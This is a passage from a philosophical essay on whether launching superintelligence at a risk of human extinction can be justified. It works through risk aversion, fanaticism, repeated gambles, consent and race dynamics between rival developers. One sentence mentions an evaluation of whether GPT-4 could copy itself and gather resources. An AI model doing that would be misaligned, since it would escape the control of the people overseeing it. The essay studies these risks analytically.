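It makes sense that these changes are small, because people who dislike the risk of a short life have reason to fear both a bad launch and a long wait for a good one. Caution is a much better argument against launching when the choice is now or never than it is for delaying a launch.

### Caution that looks like impatience

The 40-year ceiling is also equivalent to discounting future years of life at 2.5% a year. If a year of life t years from now has a weight of e^(−t/40), the total weight of the first x years is proportional to 1 − e^(−x/40), the same curve as before. At a rate of 2.5%, the earlier discounting formula therefore gives exactly the 49% found in the previous calculation.

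Bommier (2006), in *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice*, shows that the connection is more general. Standard economic models assume that people are neutral about risks to the length of their lives, apart from any discounting. Bommier drops this assumption and finds that constant aversion to such risks produces exponential discounting, at least approximately. People reach the later years of life only if they have already lived a long time, so someone who mainly fears dying early gives those years less weight. That person may seem impatient even if they don't care when good things happen.

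Some evidence suggests that people have this kind of caution. Bommier and Villeneuve (2004), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Risk to Life*, studied how the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs varies with age. With discount rates of 3% to 7%, the standard model explained at most 58% of the variation. A model that included aversion to risk over length of life explained about 95%. To fit the data well, the standard model would have needed a discount rate of −8%, which would mean that people cared more about later years than earlier ones. The model that includes this aversion also gives more weight to deaths among the young, who would lose the most in a failed launch.

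If some of people's discounting is really caution, then applying both a discount rate and a curve, as Bostrom does, may count the same attitude twice. The data can't easily separate the two, because a model with caution and no impatience can make all the same predictions as the standard model about behaviour under a given pattern of mortality (Bommier, 2007). The two models' predictions differ radically once mortality changes. A successful launch would change mortality far more than anything in the wage data, so how people save and work today is weak evidence of how much they would value 1,400 years.

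### A long future might be terrible

So far, caution has counted at least somewhat against the gamble, because the worst outcome considered was immediate death. For someone who cares about the long-term future, a billion years of misery would be much worse. Pettigrew uses this possibility to argue that a cautious person who counts all future welfare might want humanity to die out sooner.

He imagines a long happy future in which ten billion people live extremely well for a billion years, and gives it a chance of one in 100,000. An equally long miserable future is as bad as the happy one is good, but a hundred times less likely. Extinction within a century has a 1% chance, and nearly all the remaining probability goes to futures of middling value. A donor can support either a charity that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 or one that raises it by the same amount by working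 for a painless end to humanity. On average, supporting the first charity is clearly better, and the gain is worth about a billion years of excellent life.

The result reverses with r(q) = q^1.5, a milder form of caution than squared weights. The chance of the happy future counts as one in 32 million, and the chance of the miserable one as about one in seven million. The miserable future therefore gets nearly five times the weight of the happy one, so the donor should support the charity that works for extinction. Pettigrew leaves readers free to reject this conclusion, and he expects many to take it as a reason to reject the assumptions about value behind it.

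The argument depends heavily on how unlikely the happy future is. Buchak's theory most reduces the weight of small chances of very good outcomes, and the argument gives the happy future a chance of only one in 100,000. If misery stays a hundred times less likely than happiness, the result reverses again once the happy future's chance rises above about one in 10,000. With squared weights, the threshold is about 1%. Many people who want to protect the long-term future would put the happy future's chance well above either figure. Pettigrew also finds that, with r(q) = q^1.5, preventing extinction is better if the happy future is more than about 2.5 times as good as the miserable one is bad.

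Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that there are better ways to prevent a miserable future than ending humanity, such as working against permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. However cautious someone is, reducing the chance of misery by a given amount is better if it makes a good or middling future more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. They add that realistic ways of causing extinction could also make misery more likely. Rushing towards advanced AI, for example, might leave humanity powerless but alive. So even someone who accepts Pettigrew's argument has little reason to welcome a dangerous AI launch, and may not want a safe one either if it leads to a long future that could still go wrong.

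They also point out an odd consequence of Buchak's theory. Suppose there is a 70% chance that every civilisation becomes a utopia and a 30% chance that every civilisation becomes a dystopia. With squared weights, the gamble isn't worth taking on any planet. Humanity could end itself now, or wait for a 50% chance to also prevent a civilisation on a second planet. Waiting should appeal to anyone who thinks the gamble is bad. But if a utopia is worth 100 and a dystopia −100, ending humanity now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5. This is because waiting adds a middling outcome, both planets empty, which takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. The result is a reason to be wary of the theory when people can wait and learn.

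Pettigrew argues that when a decision could harm other people, even someone who isn't cautious should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. He gives the example of hikers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. The leader can't consult the others but knows that three of the eight would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains the case better. They add that following people's attitudes to risk doesn't work when a choice affects who will exist. A parent might have to choose between having a timid child with a risky future and a bold child with a safe but unexciting one. Whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude to risk would have favoured having the other. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen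 argues that no known way of combining people's attitudes to risk works both for a fixed population and for one whose members depend on the decision.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Longtermism, risk, and extinction* suggests a simpler explanation for Sheila's choice. She may expect to regret a failed gamble, and the commenter notes that ordinary expected utility can include that regret. The commenter would probably gamble if they could immediately forget having made the choice. If anticipated regret explains people's caution, it gives them little reason to fear a launch that kills everyone at once, since nobody would be left to regret it.

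### When the doomed should be bold

People in a desperate position sometimes do better by taking bigger risks. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied this in their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*. Suppose a gambler has one unit of money and needs eight. Each bet pays even money and wins with a chance of 0.4. If the gambler stakes everything each time, three wins in a row are enough, and the chance of success is 0.4³, or 6.4%. If the gambler bets one unit at a time until reaching eight or going broke, the chance is

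(1.5 − 1)/(1.5⁸ − 1) ≈ 2%,

where 1.5 is the chance of losing a bet divided by the chance of winning it. Every bet is unfavourable, so it is better to make as few of them as possible.

Being in trouble does not by itself make bold bets better for a gambler, so this example supports a desperate launch less than it seems to. If each bet had a 60% chance of winning, a gambler making small bets would succeed 35% of the time, and one making bold bets only 22%. A civilisation that can make each step safer through research is more like the gambler with these better odds.

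Betting boldly also makes sense only if the goal is all or nothing, so that seven units are worth no more to the gambler than none. The unlucky gambler who bets boldly ends up with about half a unit on average, so someone who simply wanted money would keep the one unit instead of betting.

Some goals are all-or-nothing. A patient with weeks to live might care only about seeing a grandchild born in the spring, and would be right to try a treatment that usually kills. But most people value the years they have even if they can't have more. Suppose a 30-year-old cared only about reaching 70. If they expected to die at 69, they should accept any risk short of certain death for a chance of one more year. If they were sure to reach 70, they should refuse any risk, even for centuries of extra life. Hardly anyone thinks about their own life that way. Bostrom's "full cup" view is less extreme, because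 it values every year up to about 70.

Survival looks more like an all-or-nothing goal for humanity than for a person, since a species either lasts or dies out. But under that goal, the 1,000 years a doomed civilisation can still expect count for nothing, like the gambler's one unit.

### Dying together

A failed launch would kill everyone at once, whereas if the launch were refused, the same people would die over many decades. Many people feel that a single catastrophe is worse than the same number of separate deaths, but it is hard to say why.

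Ralph Keeney, who studied how to make decisions about public risks, showed in 1980 that an aversion to catastrophe can conflict with fairness. Suppose two people have some dangerous work to do. If one of them does all of it, that person will certainly die. If they split it, each faces an independent 50% risk. Splitting it seems fairer, but it replaces exactly one death with a one-in-four chance of two deaths and a one-in-four chance of none. Someone who judges the results only by the number of deaths can prefer to split the work only if they would rather take that gamble than accept one certain death, which is the opposite of an aversion to catastrophe.

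The economist Marc Fleurbaey adds a reason based on equality of outcomes. Two people who either both live or both die end up equally well off, whereas if exactly one must die, the result is very unequal even if each faces the same 50% risk. By this standard, a 10% chance that all eight billion people die is better than the certain death of 800 million chosen at random. Concern for humanity's future again supports the opposite ranking, since the second disaster leaves survivors.

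A planner who is cautious about the average outcome also accepts less risk when everyone shares the same fate. If a launch killed each person independently, the average lifespan across eight billion people would be almost certain in advance. A planner who applied Buchak's squared weights to that average would then accept a risk of up to 97%, the same as someone with no caution. If the launch would kill either everyone or no one, the planner would accept a risk of only up to 83%.

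If killing everyone at once is ten times as bad as the loss of the years it would take from them, the acceptable risk is still 77%. Lowering that to 10% would take a factor of about 300, as it does with concern for posterity. The welfare of people now alive can't easily explain such a large factor, since each of them loses the same years whether or not everyone else dies too, and nobody would be left to grieve.

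## Tiny chances of an enormous future

If humanity's only aim is never to die out, and refusing a gamble means certain extinction, then any chance of success justifies the gamble. Refusing has no chance of achieving the aim, while a launch that is 99.9999% likely to kill everyone, but would otherwise make humanity safe forever, has a one-in-a-million chance. In the basic test, B is then zero, so any risk below 100% is acceptable.

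Setting the baseline at zero leaves out the 1,000 years that the civilisation in the earlier example can still expect. If those years count, a one-in-a-million chance is worth taking only if success brings more than a billion years. Some people who count every future generation expect more than that, so they could reach the same conclusion without treating the baseline as worthless.

Treating a future that ends as worthless is hard to defend. If every such future scores zero, a million happy years are no better than ten miserable ones, and a doomed civilisation has no reason to prevent a war next year. Lehmann's *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* describes a preference that avoids this result but still favours any gamble. A patient will die within weeks without surgery. The surgery would lead to either a long and happy life or death on the operating table. The patient would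 rather have the few weeks than die today, but chooses surgery however small its chance of success.

This preference violates John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard axioms of expected utility theory. If a long life is better than a few weeks, and a few weeks are better than immediate death, the axioms require some chance of success at which surgery and waiting are equally good. The patient has no such point. Lehmann argues that the preference isn't irrational and explains it by giving a long life infinite utility. The few weeks still matter when the only alternative is immediate death, but not when there is any chance of a long life.

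It is easy to sympathise with this patient, but comparing expected lifespans leads to nearly the same choice. If the patient would live three weeks without surgery and 30 years if it succeeded, surgery is worth having at any success rate above about one in 500. If success had infinite utility, surgery would be worth having even at a one-in-a-trillion chance, and the civilisation should give up its 1,000 years for the same odds.

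### Fifty thousand good deals

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how someone could reach such odds through a series of reasonable choices. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works 99.9% of the time, which seems an excellent deal. The next ticket is worth 100 years and works 99.8% of the time. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and makes the ticket very slightly less likely to work. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket worth 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

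It seems crazy to end up with the last ticket instead of the first, yet no single swap looks like the mistake, because each makes the expected number of years almost ten times as large. After 693 swaps, the ticket still works half the time. After about 3,500, it works 3% of the time, which is the chance of success at Bostrom's limit of 97% risk.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking such tickets is reckless, timid or intransitive. A reckless ranking puts some tiny chance of a large enough prize above any sure good, which is almost exactly what other philosophers mean by fanaticism. In a timid ranking, at some point a ticket with a slightly smaller chance of winning isn't better than the one before, however large its prize. In an intransitive ranking, each ticket is better than the one before, but the last isn't better than the first.

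These three possibilities are the only ones. Someone who isn't timid will accept each small cut in the odds for a large enough prize, and a finite number of small cuts can bring the odds down to any level above zero. If each ticket is better than the one before and the ranking is transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to give up transitivity, though they think the paradox is a fair reason to take that option more seriously. An obvious drawback is that someone who preferred each ticket to the one before, but the first ticket to the last, could pay the devil a small fee for every swap and end up with the ticket they started with.

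### The case for fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) accepts the reckless conclusion for moral decisions. In one example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one life by buying bednets against malaria or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has perhaps a one in 10^100 chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Wilkinson argues that funding the research is better, but admits that this feels wrong.

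The intuition against taking the gamble may be unreliable. In studies that Wilkinson cites, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk, and people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. People who treat a 1% chance as zero are poor judges of a chance of one in 10^100. This weakens the intuition without giving us a reason to take the gamble.

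The positive case for accepting tiny chances of enormous gains is that refusing them has implausible consequences. Suppose someone thinks that no prize with a one-in-a-million chance, however large, is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. If they think some such prize is better than saving one life for certain, their ranking changes when the prize and the sure good are both multiplied by 1,000, although the odds and proportions stay the same. If they think no such prize is better than saving one life, then even the most trivial sure good is at least as good as any prize at those odds. Then, somewhere between one in a million and certainty, there must be two almost identical chances such that an astronomical gain at the lower one is no better than a trivial gain at the higher one.

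The dependence on scale is much stranger for numbers of lives than for the length of one life. Saving 1,000 strangers seems 1,000 times as important as saving one. But many people expect their thousandth year to be worth less to them than their fortieth, so multiplying the length of their life by 1,000 wouldn't multiply its value to them by 1,000. Wilkinson also allows that people choosing for themselves may reasonably care how their one life actually turns out. The defence of fanaticism is therefore stronger for someone who takes the impersonal view than for someone who wants to live longer.

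Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their decisions depend on events they can't affect. If the total value of the world has an upper limit, a gain matters less the closer the total already is to that limit. Whether a gamble is worth taking today could then depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

One way to avoid this is to insist that adding the same known history to both options never changes their ranking. But then uncertainty about history causes a worse problem. Suppose we don't know whether the value of life in the ancient Indus Valley was enormously positive or enormously negative. Saving 1,000 lives hardly changes the chance that the total value of history exceeds any particular level. A one-in-a-million chance of a vast prize can change it more. With enough uncertainty, the gamble is at least as likely as the sure good to reach any given level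 of total value, and more likely to reach some levels. Philosophers call this stochastic dominance, and almost everyone agrees that it makes an option better.

So the person who rejected the gamble now has to take it. Yet they know that if they studied the Indus Valley until they settled the question, they would reject the gamble again, whatever they discovered. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

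The argument needs extraordinary uncertainty. In the example with 1,000 lives and a one-in-a-million chance, it works if the uncertainty is on the scale of a billion lives and extreme values are unusually likely. We may know enough about ancient history to rule that out, but we know much less about the rest of the universe. Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) offers an alternative to expected value theory based on stochastic dominance. Wilkinson reports that Tarsney thinks reasonable uncertainty about how many planets have life is enough to favour many one-in-a-billion gambles. Replacing expected value theory may therefore rule out only the gambles with the smallest chances of success.

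### Ceilings and cut-offs

The most natural way to refuse the devil is to put a ceiling on value. Once a ticket is worth nearly as much as any ticket could be, even a tiny extra risk isn't worth taking. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the kind of caution Buchak describes isn't enough without a ceiling.

A ceiling on value can also produce strange choices. Suppose a coin toss decides between ten billion years of happy life and an hour of misery. Someone offers to extend the happy life to 10^80 years in exchange for one more second of misery. If ten billion years is very close to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs the extra happy years, so the offer should be turned down. Beckstead and Thomas find that implausible.

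A ceiling on value can even favour acting on unlikely possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historical records describe an equally happy past, although historians can't quite rule out that an earlier generation forged them to hide something terrible. The inhabitants must choose between an action that helps everyone alive if the records are true and one that helps only a few people, and only if the records are false. If the records are true, value is already close to the ceiling, so helping everyone adds almost nothing. It may therefore be better to choose the action that helps only if the records were forged.

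As with lifespans, capping the value of the future rules out very few risks if the cap is high. If the best possible future is worth a million times as much as the baseline, the acceptable risk can still be as high as 99.9999%.

People could instead ignore very small probabilities, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. But any outcome becomes improbable if someone describes it in enough detail. Ten happy years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each very unlikely, and ignoring all of them would leave no outcomes to consider. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring only the best and worst extremes, such as the top and bottom one in 100,000, except to break ties.

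If we ignore chances below some cut-off, a chance just below it of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one. The cut-off also doesn't rule out gambles just above it. If the cut-off is one in 100,000, a 1.1-in-100,000 chance of a large enough prize still beats any sure good, so a launch with a 99.9989% risk of extinction could still be acceptable.

Being unsure whether value has a ceiling doesn't necessarily prevent recklessness. Suppose someone thinks it probably does but gives a little credence to a moral theory without one. If they weigh the theories by expected utility, as they would weigh ordinary risks, a large enough prize under the unlimited theory outweighs everything else. They end up reckless even though they think recklessness is probably wrong. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that this may be a reason not to weigh moral theories that way. One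 alternative is to act on whichever theory seems most likely.

### Endless futures

Fanaticism also leads to a problem when the prize could be infinite. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of some finite prize is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite prize must be too. Beckstead and Thomas call this "infinity obsession". They imagine distant descendants who could either build a wonderful utopia or look for a way to achieve infinite value, though these descendants are almost certain that it is impossible. Descendants obsessed with infinity would probably spend nearly all their resources on the search, and would continue unless they became completely certain that it was hopeless.

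Given one further plausible principle, infinity obsession means always choosing the option with the higher chance of an endless future. That option isn't necessarily a desperate AI launch. If people refuse to launch today, they might still reach an endless future by launching more safely later or finding another route. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that expected lifespans may be infinite both with and without AGI if we count exotic possibilities.

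Beckstead and Thomas suggest that the best way to pursue infinite value may be to help civilisation survive and flourish, since later generations would be better placed to find it. An AI launch that would almost certainly kill everyone is therefore a bad way to pursue it.

Fanaticism also applies to bad outcomes. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) defines it to include the claim that, for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse. If a launch has a one-in-a-million chance of a billion wonderful years, but also a one-in-a-million chance of a billion equally terrible ones, the two cancel out and launching gives up 1,000 years for nothing. A fanatic therefore has to know which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and nobody can estimate either well.

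### Double or nothing

In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing.

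Bankman-Fried was willing to play, provided the new Earth was somewhere humanity wouldn't have settled anyway. Cowen objected that playing repeatedly would end in nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Value if it is | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
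| 100 | 1 in 2 × 10^29 | 10^30 | 7.2 |

Each round raises expected value by 2%, so by that standard playing one more is always better, however many rounds someone plans to play. But a player who never stops is certain to lose everything, which is worse than never playing.

The game is related to the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 with a chance of one half, 4 with a chance of one quarter, 8 with a chance of one eighth, and so on. Its expected value is infinite, so by expected value theory it is better than any amount it could actually pay. A player who followed the theory would hand back any winnings for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless ranking has a problem of this kind, even if it isn't based on expected value, unless it violates the more basic principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every case.

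Someone who keeps taking the bet to escape a doomed baseline still faces certain extinction, usually much sooner. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, a civilisation takes 673 years to accumulate the 49% chance of extinction that a single bet carries, so betting more often than once every 673 years is more dangerous than the baseline.

The AI gamble can repeat in the same way. The civilisation in the earlier example should accept any risk below 90% to cut its hazard from 0.1% a year to 0.01%. If it survives, the same reasoning supports another gamble to reach 0.001%, and so on. Ten gambles at 85% risk each would raise the civilisation's expected lifespan from 1,000 years to almost 58,000, but leave it only about one chance in 170 million of surviving them all.

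Mild caution doesn't solve the problem. Under Bostrom's power curve for lifespans, the 51% bet isn't worth taking even once, but a bet with a 61% chance of doubling everything is worth taking every time. Someone who takes that bet ten times has only a 0.7% chance of surviving.

The philosopher Bradley Monton objects to fanaticism because we live only once, so our long shots don't have time to average out. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on decisions by countless people, and that enough long shots will eventually succeed. This is a good reply for charities, since if 1,000 donors each back a different project with a one-in-1,000 chance, there is a 63% chance that at least one project succeeds. It doesn't work for bets that risk extinction, because after the first loss nobody is left to bet again.

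This objection counts against a policy of taking every gamble with a favourable average outcome, but not against a single launch that makes humanity permanently safe. Someone who cared only about survival would stop after that launch, and would never have played Cowen's game with a world that was already safe. The objection would apply to AI if each new generation of systems brought a larger reward and a new risk of killing everyone.

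The bet came up at Bankman-Fried's sentencing for fraud. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, quotes a reporter's post from the hearing, where the judge described him as willing to toss a coin over "the continued existence of life on earth". The fraud involved spending customers' money without permission, which is wrong whatever the right attitude to risk.

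### How certain is certain extinction?

The baseline is zero only if extinction is certain without the gamble. If humanity has a 1% chance of lasting forever without it, the highest acceptable risk for someone who cares only about permanent survival is 99%. That person would still accept a launch with a 3% chance of success, but not one with a one-in-a-million chance. The smaller the chance of success, the more certain they must be that humanity would otherwise go extinct.

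When years count, a little doubt can also matter a great deal, as it did with Thorstad's numbers. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the civilisation's baseline hazard is 0.1% a year, as in the original example, and a 1% chance that it is really one in a million. The expected length of the baseline is then

0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990 years.

If the hazard is uncertain, even a one-in-a-million risk is too high for the 10,000 years that success offers. The acceptable risk was 90% when the hazard was known with certainty.

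Averaging the hazards instead would greatly underestimate the expected lifespan, because the unlikely safe case lasts so long that it accounts for about nine-tenths of the expected years. The average hazard falls only from 0.1% to 0.099% a year, which suggests a lifespan of 1,010 years. The doubt makes almost no difference to the near future, since the chance of surviving the next 1,000 years rises only from 36.8% to 37.4%.

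The result also depends on what a successful launch would do if humanity was fairly safe already.

| Effect of success | Expected years if refused | Expected years after success | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard becomes 0.01% a year in either case | 10,990 | 10,000 | None |
| Hazard falls to 0.01% if it was 0.1%, otherwise stays the same | 10,990 | 19,900 | 45% |
| Hazard falls to a tenth of its level in either case | 10,990 | 109,900 | 90% |

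The first row makes sense if 0.01% a year is the danger of living with superintelligence. In that case, a launch would make an already safe civilisation a hundred times less safe. If superintelligence can only make people safer, the doubt does less to weaken the case for gambling, and in the third row it doesn't weaken it at all.

The 1% is an illustration, not an estimate. A hazard of one in a million a year is close to the lowest bound on natural extinction risk, so reaching it would require human-made dangers to almost disappear. People might put the chance of that far above 1% if they expect treaties and better institutions to achieve it, or below 1% if they think governments are hopeless.

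The doubt also matters much less to people who don't count the distant future. With a time horizon of 10,000 years, it lowers the acceptable risk only from 84% to 83%, even if success leaves the hazard at 0.01% in either case.

People who reject fanaticism could push this reply too far themselves. A one-in-a-million chance that the baseline hazard is one in a trillion a year would add a million expected years to the baseline. A supporter of the gamble could answer with an even smaller chance of an even longer future after success, and neither side could show that the other's number was wrong. A 1% doubt about a forecast covering thousands of years is reasonable and doesn't depend on such tiny probabilities.

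### When a chance is tiny

Fanaticism is a worry about minute chances, and a 3% chance of success isn't minute. Someone can reject fanaticism and still think that a heart patient with months to live should have an operation that works 3% of the time. Ignoring probabilities below one in 100,000 wouldn't change that choice. Anyone who thinks a 97% risk is too high needs a different objection, such as the possibility of waiting for a safer launch.

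Fanaticism matters for the most extreme figures, such as the 99.9999% acceptable risk for a billion safe years and the even higher risk for settling the Virgo Supercluster.

The surgery argument can also become fanatical if the promised life grows whenever the risk does. At a 99% risk of extinction, 1,400 years aren't enough to justify a launch, but a supporter could answer that success might bring 5,000, which raises the average from 14 years to 50. If the risk were 99.9%, a promise of 50,000 years would give the same average. A supporter who keeps raising the promise is taking the devil's swaps one after another. Sticking to 1,400 years avoids this, and means refusing to launch once the risk passes 97%.

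## Taking the risk on everyone's behalf

Launching superintelligence would risk the lives of eight billion people, most of whom nobody has asked, whereas a heart patient who agrees to a dangerous operation risks their own life. Even if a launch improved the average person's prospects, it would still matter who had the right to take the risk.

### Asking the passengers

Häggström (2025) opens *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* with a taxi driver who offers to jump the gap in a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing the driver, the passenger and two of the passenger's closest relatives. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to the head of an AI company deciding whether to release a more powerful model, though the company head doesn't ask the people at risk. The model could do much more good than saving five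 minutes, but it might endanger billions of people instead of four, and nobody can calculate the odds.

The reward in the example is too small to show that a 1% risk is too high to accept for a cure for ageing. But the case for asking passengers first doesn't depend on the reward. Even a passenger who would have said yes could reasonably complain if the driver had jumped without asking.

Häggström finds one earlier case of people risking everyone's lives. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the possibility and thought it very unlikely, though they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The project went ahead anyway. Häggström finds a similar caveat in OpenAI's report on its 2023 model GPT-4, where the company wrote that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources,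 but that the risks needed more research.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. He puts his own at 2%, because many other things threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. The civilisation in the first example reached the same figure with a 50-year horizon. Häggström gives no number of his own, but he believes current risks are in double digits and well above what he would accept.

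He also warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the total would pass 50% at the 35th release. To keep the total for 35 releases at 2%, each could carry only about a 0.06% risk. The risks aren't really independent, since one model behaving well is some evidence about the next, so the total would probably grow more slowly. But if several companies each accepted a 2% risk per model, their combined risk would still far exceed 2%.

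### Whose agreement counts

In medicine, informed consent means that a patient can always refuse. Häggström doubts that this rule works for technologies that affect everyone. If each person had a veto, one refusal among eight billion people would stop a project, and technological progress would halt. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it is wrong to speak of informed consent when people can't opt out. Häggström asks for democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

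In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström asks for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" and complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. A supporter of an early launch could answer that most people would agree if they understood their own interests. Häggström calls this paternalism. He doesn't object to all paternalism, but he objects to taking a 95% risk of killing everyone to give people longer lives.

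Majority rule has a problem too, because the people with the most to lose may be outvoted. Suppose a successful launch would add 20 years to everyone's life. Without it, a third of people have 60 years left, a third have 40 and a third have 10. If they care only about their own years, the three groups would accept risks of up to 25%, 33% and 67%. A launch at a 30% risk would therefore win two-thirds of the vote, although it would shorten the lives of the youngest group by an average of four years. In reality, many of the youngest people couldn't vote.

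An election in one country would also fall far short of what Häggström wants. Most of the leading AI companies are American, but Americans are only about 4% of the people they put at risk.

### Nobody agreed to wait either

Refusing to launch also has victims who never consented. About 62 million people die each year, and a successful launch might have saved many of them. If everyone may veto a launch, it seems fair to let everyone veto a delay. But some dying people would then block every delay and some healthy people would block every launch, so a workable rule has to specify what happens when people disagree. Häggström's rule makes waiting the default.

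There are decent reasons for that default. Most of us think it is worse to kill people than to fail to save them, and a failed launch would kill people who could otherwise have lived for decades. People who are still alive can also change their minds about waiting, but nobody can reverse an extinction. These reasons are little comfort to someone with six months to live, but that person can consent only to a risk to their own life, and the launch would also endanger their children and neighbours. A hospital would not offer a treatment that had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone in the building, however much the patient wanted it.

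Yudkowsky writes that, as far as he knows, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in such danger, or asked the families. He adds that some supporters of the gamble quietly admit they would risk every adult and child on Earth for a small chance of immortality for themselves and their loved ones, which he calls villainy.

Decker points out that we put other people's lives at risk every day, by driving to work or passing on the flu. The possibility that AI might kill people therefore isn't enough to rule out launching it, and we have to ask how likely it is. That seems right, but a 10% launch risk is about a thousand times an American's chance of dying on the road in a given year, which is roughly 0.01%. Drivers also endanger each other more or less equally, under traffic laws that voters can change.

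Very small risks are harder to object to. Häggström calculates that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would kill 8,000 people on average, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But about as many people die of ordinary causes every 70 minutes. A model that brought forward a cure for ageing by even a day would save more lives on average than it took. Most models wouldn't bring a cure forward, and Häggström doesn't treat the calculation as decisive.

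If a worldwide vote delayed a launch with a 50% risk by a year, 62 million people would die before the launch and lose a 50% chance of a much longer life. On average, about 31 million of them would have gotten that longer life. Safety work during the year would save about as many people on average if it cut the risk by about 0.4 percentage points. So the delay isn't a strong reason not to ask everyone, provided researchers use the time well.

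### When the alternative is a rival's AI

All this assumes that someone can refuse the risk on humanity's behalf, which a single company or government usually can't do. It expects a rival to carry on if it stops, so the alternative it weighs is a world with the rival's superintelligence.

Let p be the risk that the developer's own launch kills everyone and p′ the risk that the rival's does. Suppose the developer thinks that success in the rival's hands would be worth a fraction f of its own success. Launching first is then better if

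1 − p > f(1 − p′), or equivalently p < 1 − f(1 − p′).

If the developer trusts the rival as much as itself, f is 1 and it only has to be the safer of the two. If it expects the rival to launch at a 50% risk, it will accept a 49% risk, however long humanity could have lasted without either launch. If it thinks the rival's success would be only 60% as good as its own, it will accept a risk of up to 70%, so it might launch a system more dangerous than the one it fears, and the rival may be reasoning the same way.

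The formula also assumes that the first launch prevents the second. If a developer launches an AI with a 10% risk of extinction and this stops a rival from launching one with a 20% risk, humanity's chance of survival rises from 80% to 90%. If the rival launches anyway and the risks are independent, the chance of survival falls to 72%.

Suppose that two equally advanced developers can each wait for safety work or race ahead. The risk of killing everyone is 10% if both wait, 25% if one races and 40% if both race. A developer that races alone launches first; otherwise, each has an even chance of being first. Each developer values its own success at 100, its rival's success at 60, a future without superintelligence at 50 and extinction at zero. If both wait, success is worth an average of 80 to each developer, so each has an expected value of 0.9 × 80 = 72. The table gives one developer's expected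 value in each case.

| | The rival waits | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This developer waits | 72 | 45 |
| This developer races | 75 | 48 |

Racing is better for each side whatever the rival does, so both race, and each ends up with 48 when it could have had 72. Both would even prefer that nobody ever built superintelligence, an outcome they value at 50. If that were the alternative to racing, neither would accept a risk above 37.5% for an even chance of being first. But the alternative is letting the rival race alone, so each will accept a risk of up to 44%.

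This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. The developers in the example race because they don't trust each other. They aren't greedy, and they fear extinction as much as anyone. If each valued the other's success at more than two-thirds of its own, each would prefer to wait, whatever the other did. Inspections could also help. If each could immediately see the other start to race, and would race in response, its choice would be between 72 (both wait) and 48 (both race).

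Distrust has played a large part in the history of the real companies. As Häggström tells it, DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. OpenAI's founders had similar ideals but didn't trust DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later didn't trust OpenAI. He thinks the companies are driven partly by the belief that someone else will build superintelligence anyway, and partly by overconfidence and commercial pressure, but he insists that explaining their behaviour this way doesn't excuse it.

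Governments reason in a similar way. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage. Häggström replies that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be more willing than American ones to destroy the world. He is probably right, but that isn't enough to prevent a race, since the two developers in the example fear extinction equally and still race. The two sides would also need to trust each other more or be able to check what the other was doing.

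### What insiders argued in 2026

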